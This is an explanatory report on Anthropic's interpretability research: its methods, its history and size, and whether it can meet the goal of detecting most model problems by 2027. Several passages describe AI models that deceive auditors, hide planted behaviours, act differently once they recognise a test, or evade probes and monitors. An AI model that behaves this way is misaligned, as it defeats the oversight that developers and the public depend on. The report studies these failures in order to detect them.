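# Anthropic's interpretability team and its aim of detecting most model problems by 2027

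## What is interpretability, and what would it mean to audit a model with it?

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence model by studying the computations inside it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has had an interpretability group since the company was founded in 2021. The group works mostly on mechanistic interpretability, which means they try to identify the parts of a network and the steps by which those parts turn an input into an output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that this research should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

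### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which no engineer chooses. Training starts with random weights, runs text through the network, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers design this process without needing to understand the mechanisms it produces, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases they do not understand them.

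An ordinary program such as a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote the tipping function. Amodei points out that no one wrote a comparable function for a model that summarises a financial document. The mechanisms a model learns can also be unlike anything a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. Researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

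Whoever runs the model can read every number in it. Text enters the network as one list of numbers per token, and each layer turns those lists into new ones by multiplying them by weights, adding up the results and, in the simplest designs, replacing negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, activations change with every text. They are therefore the closest thing there is to a record of how the model arrived at a particular answer, but they have no labels to show what they represent.

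### More concepts than neurons

Researchers can try to label a network's units, called neurons, one at a time by checking which inputs make each one active. This worked to some extent in image networks, where they found neurons for wheels and for cars, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

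The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a pattern across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a layer has only two activations and has to keep track of three concepts, say Texas, bread and sarcasm. It can assign them these patterns, which are three arrows pointing 120 degrees apart:

- Texas: (1, 0)
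- bread: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sarcasm: (−0.5, −0.87)

A sentence about Texas produces the activations (1, 0). To measure how much of a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern, number by number, and adds the results. This gives 1 for Texas and −0.5 each for bread and sarcasm, and once the negative values become zero, the readings are exactly right. For a sentence about Texan bread, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for bread and zero for sarcasm, so the right concepts register at half strength. If all three concepts are present, their patterns cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are zero.

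This arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to see when it is worth tolerating crosstalk between patterns, which they call interference. One network had to store five concepts in two numbers. When all five came up often, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the concepts rarer, their networks began to store more of them, with some interference. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, though language models do have neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, as one would expect if it does.

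A person who looks at either of the two activations in the Texas example sees a jumble. What one would like to recover is the three patterns, or features, a feature being a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder takes the list of activations, x, and computes a strength f for each of a large number of candidate features, again by multiplying by weights, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. The decoder holds a direction d for each feature and tries to rebuild the original activations by adding the directions up in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant b:

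x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and the number λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for sparsity. (The directions all have length one. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

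The penalty is needed because different combinations of features can rebuild the same activations equally well. In the example, Texas at strength 1 rebuilds the activations (1, 0) perfectly, but so does Texas at strength 1.5 together with bread and sarcasm at 0.5 each. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The whole method depends on the assumption that the sparser account is also the truer one.

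Bricken and colleagues used this method to split 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of which made sense to people. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using autoencoders with up to about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. A person or another model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature in Sonnet, for example, stood for the Golden Gate Bridge.

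The resulting list is far from complete. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones, which may leave as much as 35 per cent unexplained, and roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also had no gold-standard way to assess whether one set of features was better than another. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Failing to find a worrying concept in such a list is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

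### Circuits, steering and probes

Features show which concepts are active in a model, but not what the model does with them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output. The best-known example is in its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Claude model. Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do so because it has memorised a similar sentence, or because it computes the answer in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

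To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features stand in for most of Haiku's neurons, and graphed which active features increased the activity of others. The "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and taking a shortcut at the same time.

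A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activations in the real model to see how its behaviour changes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features, found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is hard to explain by memorisation alone.

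The finding does not seem limited to Claude or to Anthropic's tools. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic way of describing such graphs, tests the same question on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Steering a group of components labelled "Dallas Texas" left the probability of "Austin" at 52.7 per cent, while steering any of several groups that had little effect left it at 94 per cent or more. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead.

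Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are the successes, and that each captures only a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

Steering is also a way to change a model. Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in a version of Claude, which then brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations about other things.

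A simpler tool is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that involve a concept, find the direction they share, and measure how far new activations point in that direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a three-neuron model whose activations for cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35), which becomes the "cat direction". Probes require few resources, but someone has to name the concept first, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects a correlation, so the model may not use what the probe finds.

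### Auditing a model

That limitation matters a good deal for alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. An ordinary test measures a known worry, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but an auditor looks for unwanted tendencies without knowing in advance what they are. The model might flatter its users, invent citations, or secretly favour one country's interests, and a probe for flattery won't detect the secret loyalty. Sparse autoencoders are attractive here because they produce features without anyone having to guess the problem beforehand, although somebody still has to pick the relevant ones out of millions.

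Amodei compares the long-run ideal to a brain scan. This check-up would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to query a system and observe its outputs. An auditor with this access can also write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the auditor can read that too. White-box access adds the weights and activations, which lets the auditor use the methods described above (sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes and steering) as well as natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes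 an activation in words.

Black-box testing is adequate for many problems. A model that flatters people will also do so in front of an auditor, and its behaviour is what matters. The case for examining a model's internals rests on the possibility that it deceives, because the evidence then comes from the model under suspicion. Amodei likens this to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking him. How he answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden behaviour and found that it often confessed when asked. After they trained it further on examples in which it gave nothing away, it confessed much less often but kept the behaviour. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well until the test ends.

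Researchers hope that a model's activations will reveal what its answers conceal. If a model gives a false answer while internally representing the true one, the true answer should be somewhere in the computation, perhaps with some trace of the decision to withhold it. I think this hope is reasonable but easy to overstate.

Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into them, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model needs some concept of deception to summarise a spy novel. If developers use a probe during training to penalise a concept, training may move the concept to a different direction, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and the probe's failure to detect it would then mean very little. Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect of an intervention on the model's outputs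 as the most important check on their findings, and the same standard seems right for an audit. A suspicious feature is a reason to investigate, and it becomes much stronger evidence if steering it changes what the model does.

White-box work requires a model's weights, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's, so outsiders learn about most of these investigations from the company's own documents. When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a system card covering the model's capabilities, tests and risks. The card includes the alignment assessment, a pre-release study of whether the model behaves as intended. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports on the risks its models pose, under its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing severe risks.

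## How did the group begin, and how large has it become?

Anthropic's interpretability group grew out of research on image recognition. Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, spent four years at Google Brain, a Google laboratory for neural networks, building tools to visualise the inside of a network. He then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and later started Anthropic with several colleagues. He has no university degree, according to the presenter of 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for young people who want to do research or start a company instead of studying.

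### From image networks to language models

According to Amodei, the early era of mechanistic interpretability ran from 2014 to 2020 and focused on networks that process images. Researchers could trace how the neuron for cars combined signals from wheel neurons, active below the car, with other visual evidence. Olah and his colleagues published a series of articles on such circuits in Distill, an online journal he had helped found.

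Some of their last work on images already involved language. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs pictures with captions, and found neurons that responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared. One neuron responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and words such as "lemon" and "banana". Olah told 80,000 Hours that one would not expect to find this in a vision model.

Olah agreed that scale was the main drawback of his approach. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood by then had about 50,000 parameters (another word for weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. But he was optimistic about overcoming this. Networks seem to reuse the same motifs, and recognising one can sometimes simplify the analysis tenfold. There might also be larger structures to study, much as a biologist can study tissues instead of single cells.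 And if the stakes were high enough, people might be willing to devote a great deal of human labour to auditing a network.

At best, he hoped, this would let researchers understand everything in a powerful system and be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. At the least, they would catch some problems some of the time, and developers would get a second chance to build the system properly. The aim Amodei announced four years later lies somewhere between the two.

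According to Amodei, the founders made interpretability central to Anthropic's direction when they started the company, and applied it to language models. The group had to start partly afresh, because language models are transformers, which differ in design from most of the image networks Olah had studied. The group set up a website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it asked whether a transformer could be turned back into a computer program that people understand. Distill had paused publication, so the website also took over its role as a home for interactive articles.

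### Two years of small models

The group's first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came out in December 2021. It set out a mathematical way to break transformers down and demonstrated it on toy models, which are far smaller than any commercial system. The researchers were already preparing to study larger models. With the paper, they released other material, including exercises, recordings of informal talks, and a description of Garcon, their software for examining large models.

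In March 2022 they published a paper on induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more probable. They explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it.

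The group still could not make sense of most individual neurons. In June 2022 the researchers changed the activation function, a formula inside the network, and found that a larger share of neurons then seemed to correspond to concepts people could understand. However, a developer would have to build a model this way from the start, so the method offers little help with existing models. Three months later, Elhage and colleagues published a study of superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer neurons. The study helped explain why neurons were hard to interpret but did less to solve the problem. Amodei writes that superposition held up progress for a while, and the group published its first large set of features from a language model 13 months after that study.

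Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a post written to recruit engineers, gives the 2021 framework and the 2022 work on superposition as examples of papers that required relatively little engineering. Networks that store five concepts in two numbers need hardly any computing power, and the hard part was working out which questions to study with them.

### How scaling turned the work into engineering

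Sparse autoencoders increased the group's need for data and computing hardware. An autoencoder learns features from examples, so finding more features takes more activations, storage and processors. In the earliest experiments, the training data fitted on a single GPU. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023, Anthropic had 100 billion data points of about one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. Yet the model under study had only one layer with 512 neurons, whose activations take up about a kilobyte per token at two bytes each. A larger model produces more activations for every token.

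Even shuffling this data became a serious problem. The team has to shuffle it because an autoencoder that receives activations in their original order can learn patterns that come only from that order. At first the researchers split the shuffle among many jobs, each of which read all the data and wrote out only its share of the result. With 100 jobs and 100 terabytes, that would mean reading 10,000 terabytes. The shuffle took hours, and later days.

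The method that replaced it works in passes. Each job reads only its own portion of the data, shuffles it and deals it out into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth is still jumbled, but it can now be shuffled separately in the same way. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, one pass turns a shuffle of 100 terabytes into 100 shuffles of one terabyte. A second pass reduces these to ten gigabytes each, and the machines finish them in memory on the third. The researchers adapted this from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, and they don't claim that it is new or the best available. They needed a working method so they could return to their experiments.

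Displaying the results was another such problem. For each feature, the team searched 100 million tokens of text for passages that activated it at different strengths. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which made 3.4 quadrillion combinations of token and feature. The team therefore split both the text and the features among many machines. Each machine kept the strongest examples from its slice, along with some random ones, and a second pass merged the results.

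The researchers also want to see how strongly the feature responds to the words around each example. Those words are scattered across the whole collection, and at first each machine had to search for them there. The team added another pass that reads the collection in order and copies the activations for each group of features into a separate file, so a machine responsible for a group could read only the data it needed.

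The autoencoders also became too large for a single GPU. Strad, a blogger who summarised a recorded discussion among the team's researchers, reports that they had to work out how to split an autoencoder's parameters across several GPUs. The mathematics stayed fairly simple, and the difficulty was in the engineering.

Anthropic concluded that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability research. Its examples are specific enough to be convincing, even though they come from a post meant to recruit engineers. When the team started on sparse autoencoders, nobody knew whether they would work, and the researchers invested in better infrastructure only as their experiments succeeded, without having planned to build a large system. Team members often moved between research and engineering, which is why Anthropic was looking for generalists.

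By May 2024 the group had moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger than the one from the previous October. It now had over 30 million features to label, by Amodei's count. At one minute each, a person would need at least 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to label them all. The group instead uses an AI system to label them, a method Amodei calls autointerpretability.

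The methods in the 2025 circuit tracing papers again relied on researchers to read each graph and decide what it showed. Amodei wrote that April that the group had found only a small number of circuits, through a manual process, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search. Olah's 2021 idea that one could audit a network with enough human labour now looks expensive. The group would have to grow enormously to cover one model by reading graphs by hand, so its size matters less than how much of its work it can automate.

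### How many people?

The most recent known first-hand count is more than two years old. In June 2024, a month after the Sonnet paper, Anthropic said the interpretability team had 18 members and was growing quickly. Their backgrounds included neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering. More of them worked in San Francisco than anywhere else, and the others were in Boston, New York, Seattle and London. The team wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would have brought it to at least 25 people if nobody left.

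Later statements describe growth without giving a number. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic is "doubling down on interpretability" and mentions open posts for research scientists and research engineers. In an undated job advertisement, Anthropic calls interpretability one of its "core research bets on AI safety" and says it is actively adding engineers and scientists to the team. The advertisement is good evidence that the company wanted more people, but not of how many it hired.

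An estimate of about 50 people, with a range of 40 to 60, also circulates, but it comes from a wiki entry that lists "no published source" for it. The number is plausible for a team that had 18 members in 2024 and kept hiring, but 35 or 90 would be plausible too, so it isn't reliable enough to cite as a measurement.

Better figures are available for the whole company. Pasricha's article *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in a single year, apparently 2023. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

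| Date | Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 18 | Anthropic | Members of the interpretability team |
| June 2024 | At least 7 | Anthropic | Posts the team wanted to fill |
| Undated | About 50 (40 to 60) | A wiki, with no published source | Members of the interpretability team |
| Start of the year, apparently 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | All employees |
| Later the same year | 300 | Pasricha | All employees |
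| End of 2024 | About 940 | IBTimes UK, from the registration statement | All employees |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | IBTimes UK, from the registration statement | All employees |

In the middle of 2024, the team's 18 people made up roughly 2 to 6 per cent of Anthropic's staff, if the company then had between 300 and 940 employees. The team's share in 2026 is uncertain. It would need about 100 members to have kept even a 2 per cent share, and if the wiki's guess of 50 is right, its share would be just under 1 per cent. A falling share wouldn't necessarily mean less research, since a company with more customers also hires more people to sell its products and keep them running. In late 2026, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and announced a change in the team's priorities, so a count from that autumn might already be out of date.

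The author lists of the group's papers are public and dated, and they give a rough idea of how many people a project involved, but they are a poor guide to the size of the team. Anthropic describes the borders between its research teams as porous, and a paper may well credit people from other teams who contributed an experiment or some infrastructure. It may also credit people who left before it came out. It will omit new members who joined too late to contribute and anyone who spent the year on another project.

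Adding up the author lists from several papers gives an even less reliable count, because it counts some people more than once. Templeton was an author of both the 2023 and 2024 autoencoder papers, and Lindsey was an author of both 2025 circuit tracing papers. A longer list might mean that the team had grown, or only that more people from elsewhere in Anthropic had helped.

The group's output is a similarly weak measure of its size. From May 2023 the researchers also published collections of small results, called *Circuits Updates*, and in early 2024 these came out every month. This suggests the team had more projects under way than it had time to write up in full, but a small team that likes to share unfinished work would produce the same record.

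### Leadership and place in the company

Olah is most closely associated with the group. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, lists him as Interpretability Research Lead, but no known first-hand statement confirms who manages the team now. The search for two managers in June 2024 implies that the group was becoming too large for one person to supervise. According to the undated advertisement, however, there were no openings for research managers.

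Olah, who founded the team, is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which may give him more standing than the head of a research team would normally have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which a company belonging to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders, presumably including Olah, will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. However, a separate trust has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Stockholders also don't ordinarily vote on research budgets or on which model to release, so Olah's shares are weak evidence of the team's influence.

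Anthropic's website lists Interpretability as a separate research team, alongside Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do. The Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and develops ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Its subject overlaps with the problems that interpretability researchers hope to detect, and Anthropic said in 2024 that the Interpretability team collaborated with Alignment more than with any other team. The website lists 50 posts under Alignment and 35 under Interpretability, but posts vary too much in length and effort to show which team is larger.

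Some of the group's research also comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers who work on safety projects with mentors from the company. Anthropic's June collection, *Circuits Updates* (2026), includes a fellows' project on a new variant of the sparse autoencoder. The team asks readers to treat the collection like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Fellows add to what the group can investigate, but any figure for the team's size depends partly on whether it counts them, and either choice is reasonable.

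In the June 2024 post, Anthropic linked the team's choice of projects to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version then in force committed Anthropic to reaching certain safety milestones before it developed or deployed models above corresponding levels of capability. The researchers considered the state of the field, the problems they were in a position to tackle, and how their work could affect those milestones. Anthropic described the day-to-day research as "very exploratory".

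## What exactly did Amodei say interpretability would do by 2027?

In April 2025, ten months after Anthropic had called its interpretability team's daily work exploratory, Amodei set the goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He put the phrase in quotation marks himself but doesn't say where it comes from. The goal takes up half a sentence in an essay of several thousand words, most of which explains why the research is urgent.

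### Why interpretability had to hurry

Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. Developers who cannot see the mechanism behind a model's behaviour cannot predict when it will cause unintended harm, and they struggle to rule that out. Opacity also makes misuse hard to prevent, because there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and developers can discover them only by trial. If developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

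Amodei also discusses deception, where a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence. Because models are opaque, it is hard to tell how serious this danger is. Experimenters had made models lie in somewhat artificial set-ups, but in April 2025 Amodei knew of no solid real-world evidence of a model deceiving people to gain power. The debate therefore rested on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. If "smoking gun" evidence ever appears, he thinks it will most likely come from interpretability.

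Amodei sees the work as urgent because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He believes that nobody can stop the technology but that people can influence the order in which things happen, so he wants to speed up interpretability. He asks other companies and academics to work on it, and he wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices and to restrict chip exports to China. The export restrictions might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.

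It is uncertain whether a model's activations are much better evidence of deception than its behaviour, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has since questioned this. Amodei based his optimism on recent results, including an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a problem that colleagues had planted in a model.

### A goal, a bet and an expectation

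The 2027 aim is Anthropic's goal. Amodei also bets that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, which means by 2030 to 2035. He thinks such tests will likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, a high tier of the Responsible Scaling Policy at the time. He gives no date for this.

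Press reports combined these statements. The day after the essay came out, Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that brain scans of models could take five to ten years but "will be necessary" for testing and deploying future models. This merges Amodei's bet with his expectation and presents a likely part of the process as a requirement. The headline also gives 2027 as the date for decoding AI as a whole. ZME Science described the MRI as Anthropic's "moonshot goal", mentioned the 2027 aim further down and left out the five to ten years, so a reader could easily take 2027 as the date for the MRI. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, omits the 2027 aim and presents Amodei's personal bet as a projection by "AI companies".

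These differences affect how to judge the outcome, because Anthropic can miss a goal without having predicted anything false, whereas a bet is a forecast that can turn out wrong. The two dates are compatible if the 2027 aim is a more modest milestone, so that researchers would be able to notice most problems in 2027 and diagnose them, even in very advanced models, some years later. Amodei doesn't explain how the two dates relate.

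By his dates, very powerful AI could arrive in 2027 and the MRI in 2030, a three-year gap that is longer than the lead he hopes to gain from export controls. Either the research has to speed up, or the tools that exist in 2027 have to be good enough.

### What the wording leaves open

Medicine has standard measures of how reliably a test detects a condition. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, distinguishes two of them in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Amodei uses the word "reliably" but gives no equivalent of either figure.

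An auditor needs a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, because anyone can catch every problem by raising the alarm every time. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that combined a guard model, which screens for misaligned behaviour, with a detector for unfamiliar cases. It caught an average of 34.9 per cent of misaligned cases at a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, and 56.3 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. Whether this monitor detects "most" problems depends on how many false alarms its users will accept.

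Even a low rate of false alarms can leave an audit with more false alarms than correct ones. Investigators might check a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which it has ten. If they detect 95 per cent of the real problems and raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest, they will have nine or ten correct alarms and about 20 false ones.

Interpretability tools can also become less reliable with use. Amodei wants interpretability to be an independent check on a model, like an exam whose questions the students haven't seen. He therefore warns developers against training production models on the tools' output or consulting the tools too often while adjusting a training run, because information about the test would leak into the training.

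Judging whether "most" problems have been detected requires a list of problems and a way of weighting them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten software defects in an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than a single defect on the sign-in screen. A tester who found only the ten would have found 91 per cent of the defects but missed the one that threatens the most users. Weighting by severity would also change the score, because a model's rare inclination to sabotage safety research might matter more than a hundred common factual errors.

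Amodei comes closest to defining "model problems" in his list of what a brain scan should identify. The list includes lying, power-seeking and jailbreaks, but also the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. Strengths are not problems, and he doesn't say whether a weakness such as bad arithmetic would count as one. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 23 April 2025, the day before Amodei's, is mainly about a narrower class of problems, misalignment severe enough to cause unrecoverable harm. Even for this class, its author sees no sharp line in behavioural tests between a model's errors and its intentional bad behaviour.

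According to the same essay, no single method is likely to be robust enough to rely on, but half a dozen, including interpretability, should together detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in early systems of roughly human-expert ability. Amodei likewise notes that interpretability isn't the only tool for reducing risk, but his stated aim is for interpretability to detect the problems. If an ordinary test raises a suspicion and an interpretability feature then confirms it, either method could be credited with finding the problem.

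Strictly, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, about 20 months after the essay, but many people would accept a result as late as December 2027. Amodei also doesn't say whether the tools must work on the newest models of that year or only on models that researchers have had time to study.

Amodei names no test, threshold or judge for the aim, and no consequence for missing it. He argues that governments shouldn't yet require interpretability scans, because it isn't clear what a law should make companies do. Anyone judging the 2027 aim would also lack clear criteria. The Federation of American Scientists suggests in its memo that NIST, the US standards institute, could develop standard measures for interpretability, but says this may be premature.

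### What a detection rate implies

Suppose a model has ten problems, and an audit finds each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. On average it finds six, which is most of them. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006, so it misses at least one about 99.4 per cent of the time. Only about 63 per cent of such audits would find a majority, meaning six or more. Even at a detection rate of 0.95, an audit would miss at least one problem about 40 per cent of the time.

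| Chance of finding each problem | Average found out of ten | Chance of missing at least one of ten | Chance of missing at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Independence is a strong assumption here. If whatever hides one problem hides them all, an audit with a detection rate of 0.6 finds all ten problems 60 per cent of the time and none 40 per cent of the time. It might instead find the same six every time. The average is six in every case, but if the audit always misses the same four, repeating it doesn't help, and those four might include the deception that made people want to look inside the model.

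Combining methods raises the same issue. Six independent methods that each catch 60 per cent of problems would together miss only 0.4 per cent, but six with identical blind spots would still miss 40 per cent. *Putting up Bumpers* calls for "largely-independent" lines of defence, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats shared failures among safety techniques as a crucial question for the field. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) warned that using AI to automate interpretability could make interpretability's failures more correlated with those of other approaches to safety.

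### Why nobody knows the total

A detection rate is the number of problems detected divided by the total number of problems, and for a real model that total is unknown. Researchers who plant ten problems in a model know about those ten, but in a model that a company has trained for release, they can count only the problems that somebody has found.

Medical researchers handle this with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the condition, which can include following up patients over time. The FDA advises that without such a standard, a study can report only how often two tests agree, and both tests can be wrong when they agree. A larger study doesn't remove the bias. If a model deceives people only when the stakes are high, following up might mean waiting until the deception causes harm.

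Some problems are also too rare to appear in testing. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 test queries, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) could forecast a behaviour's emergence across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, by extrapolating from the test queries most likely to produce it. They have to specify the behaviour first, so their method cannot count kinds of problem that nobody has thought of.

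Capture–recapture, a statistical method from ecology, uses the overlap between independent searches to estimate what they have missed. If one team finds 12 problems and another finds ten, with six in common, the second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total, and the teams have found 16 of them. But teams with similar tools tend to find the same problems. With nine in common, the estimate drops to about 13, the number the teams have already found. They would conclude that they had found everything, even if there were others their tools could not detect.

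One can also estimate how likely the next user is to meet an unseen problem without estimating the total number of problems. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas divide the number of problems that test users have reported exactly once by the number of reports. Ten such problems in 500 reports give an estimate of 2 per cent. The estimate is conservative only on average, though they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, an estimate from 25 reports matched or exceeded the true value just 53 per cent of the time.

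The estimate also depends on who does the sampling. *STADS* (2018) applies similar statistics to fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs. After 100 hours of one fuzzing campaign, the chance that the next input would reveal a new path through the software was about two in 100 million. That figure applies to the generated inputs and is a poor guide to what a customer will run into. An auditor who writes strange prompts on purpose is also unlike a typical user.

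### What would count as success

On a weak reading, Anthropic would meet the goal if, by 31 December 2027, auditors with interpretability tools among their methods found more than half of the problems on an agreed list of known types, at a stated rate of false alarms. Colleagues could have planted these problems, and the models wouldn't need to be the most capable ones.

On a strong reading, the deadline is 1 January 2027 and interpretability itself has to detect the problems in Anthropic's most capable models. For most kinds of serious problem, it would have to find perhaps 95 per cent of cases with few false alarms, including problems nobody had listed in advance. Somebody outside the team would need to set the thresholds beforehand and keep the answers secret. Because nobody knows how many problems the models really have, even a good result would be indirect evidence. It would have to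 come from planted problems that resemble natural ones, and from a record of audits that missed few of the serious problems later found in released models.

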